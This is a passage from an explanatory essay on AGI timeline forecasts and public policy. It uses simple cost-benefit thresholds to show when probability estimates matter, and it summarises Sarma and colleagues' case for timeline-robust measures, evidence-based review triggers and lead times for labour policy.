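If the preparation costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $10 billion, it is worthwhile at any probability above 10%. Both the 29% estimate, which includes LeCun's statement, and the 35% estimate without it exceed that threshold, so his statement doesn't change the decision. If the same preparation cost $3.2 billion, the threshold would be 32%, and the 6-point difference would reverse the decision. The weight of a statement is therefore a poor guide to its practical importance until the reader knows what decision depends on it.

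Sarma and colleagues compare AGI with a conflict over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing how likely it is. They also give the case against leaning too far towards short timelines. Money spent on speculative dangers is not available for present ones. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups, and nobody can count the research that such rules prevent. If the possible loss L is large enough, even a tiny probability p can justify almost any expense.

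They favour measures that are useful no matter when AGI comes, such as public bodies with the staff to test AI systems. For measures that make sense only on a short timeline, they suggest deciding in advance what evidence would prompt a review. Their examples include AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own and AI that automates more than half of AI research.

The right lead time also depends on the decision. Sarma and colleagues would tie safety measures to demonstrated abilities and plan for the shorter of the plausible timelines, while help for displaced workers can largely wait until effects on jobs are visible. But governments need years to set up retraining programmes and unemployment insurance, so they have to start before they know whether they will need them. Two officials who accept the 29% estimate may still choose differently if one is responsible for security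 and the other for a training budget.
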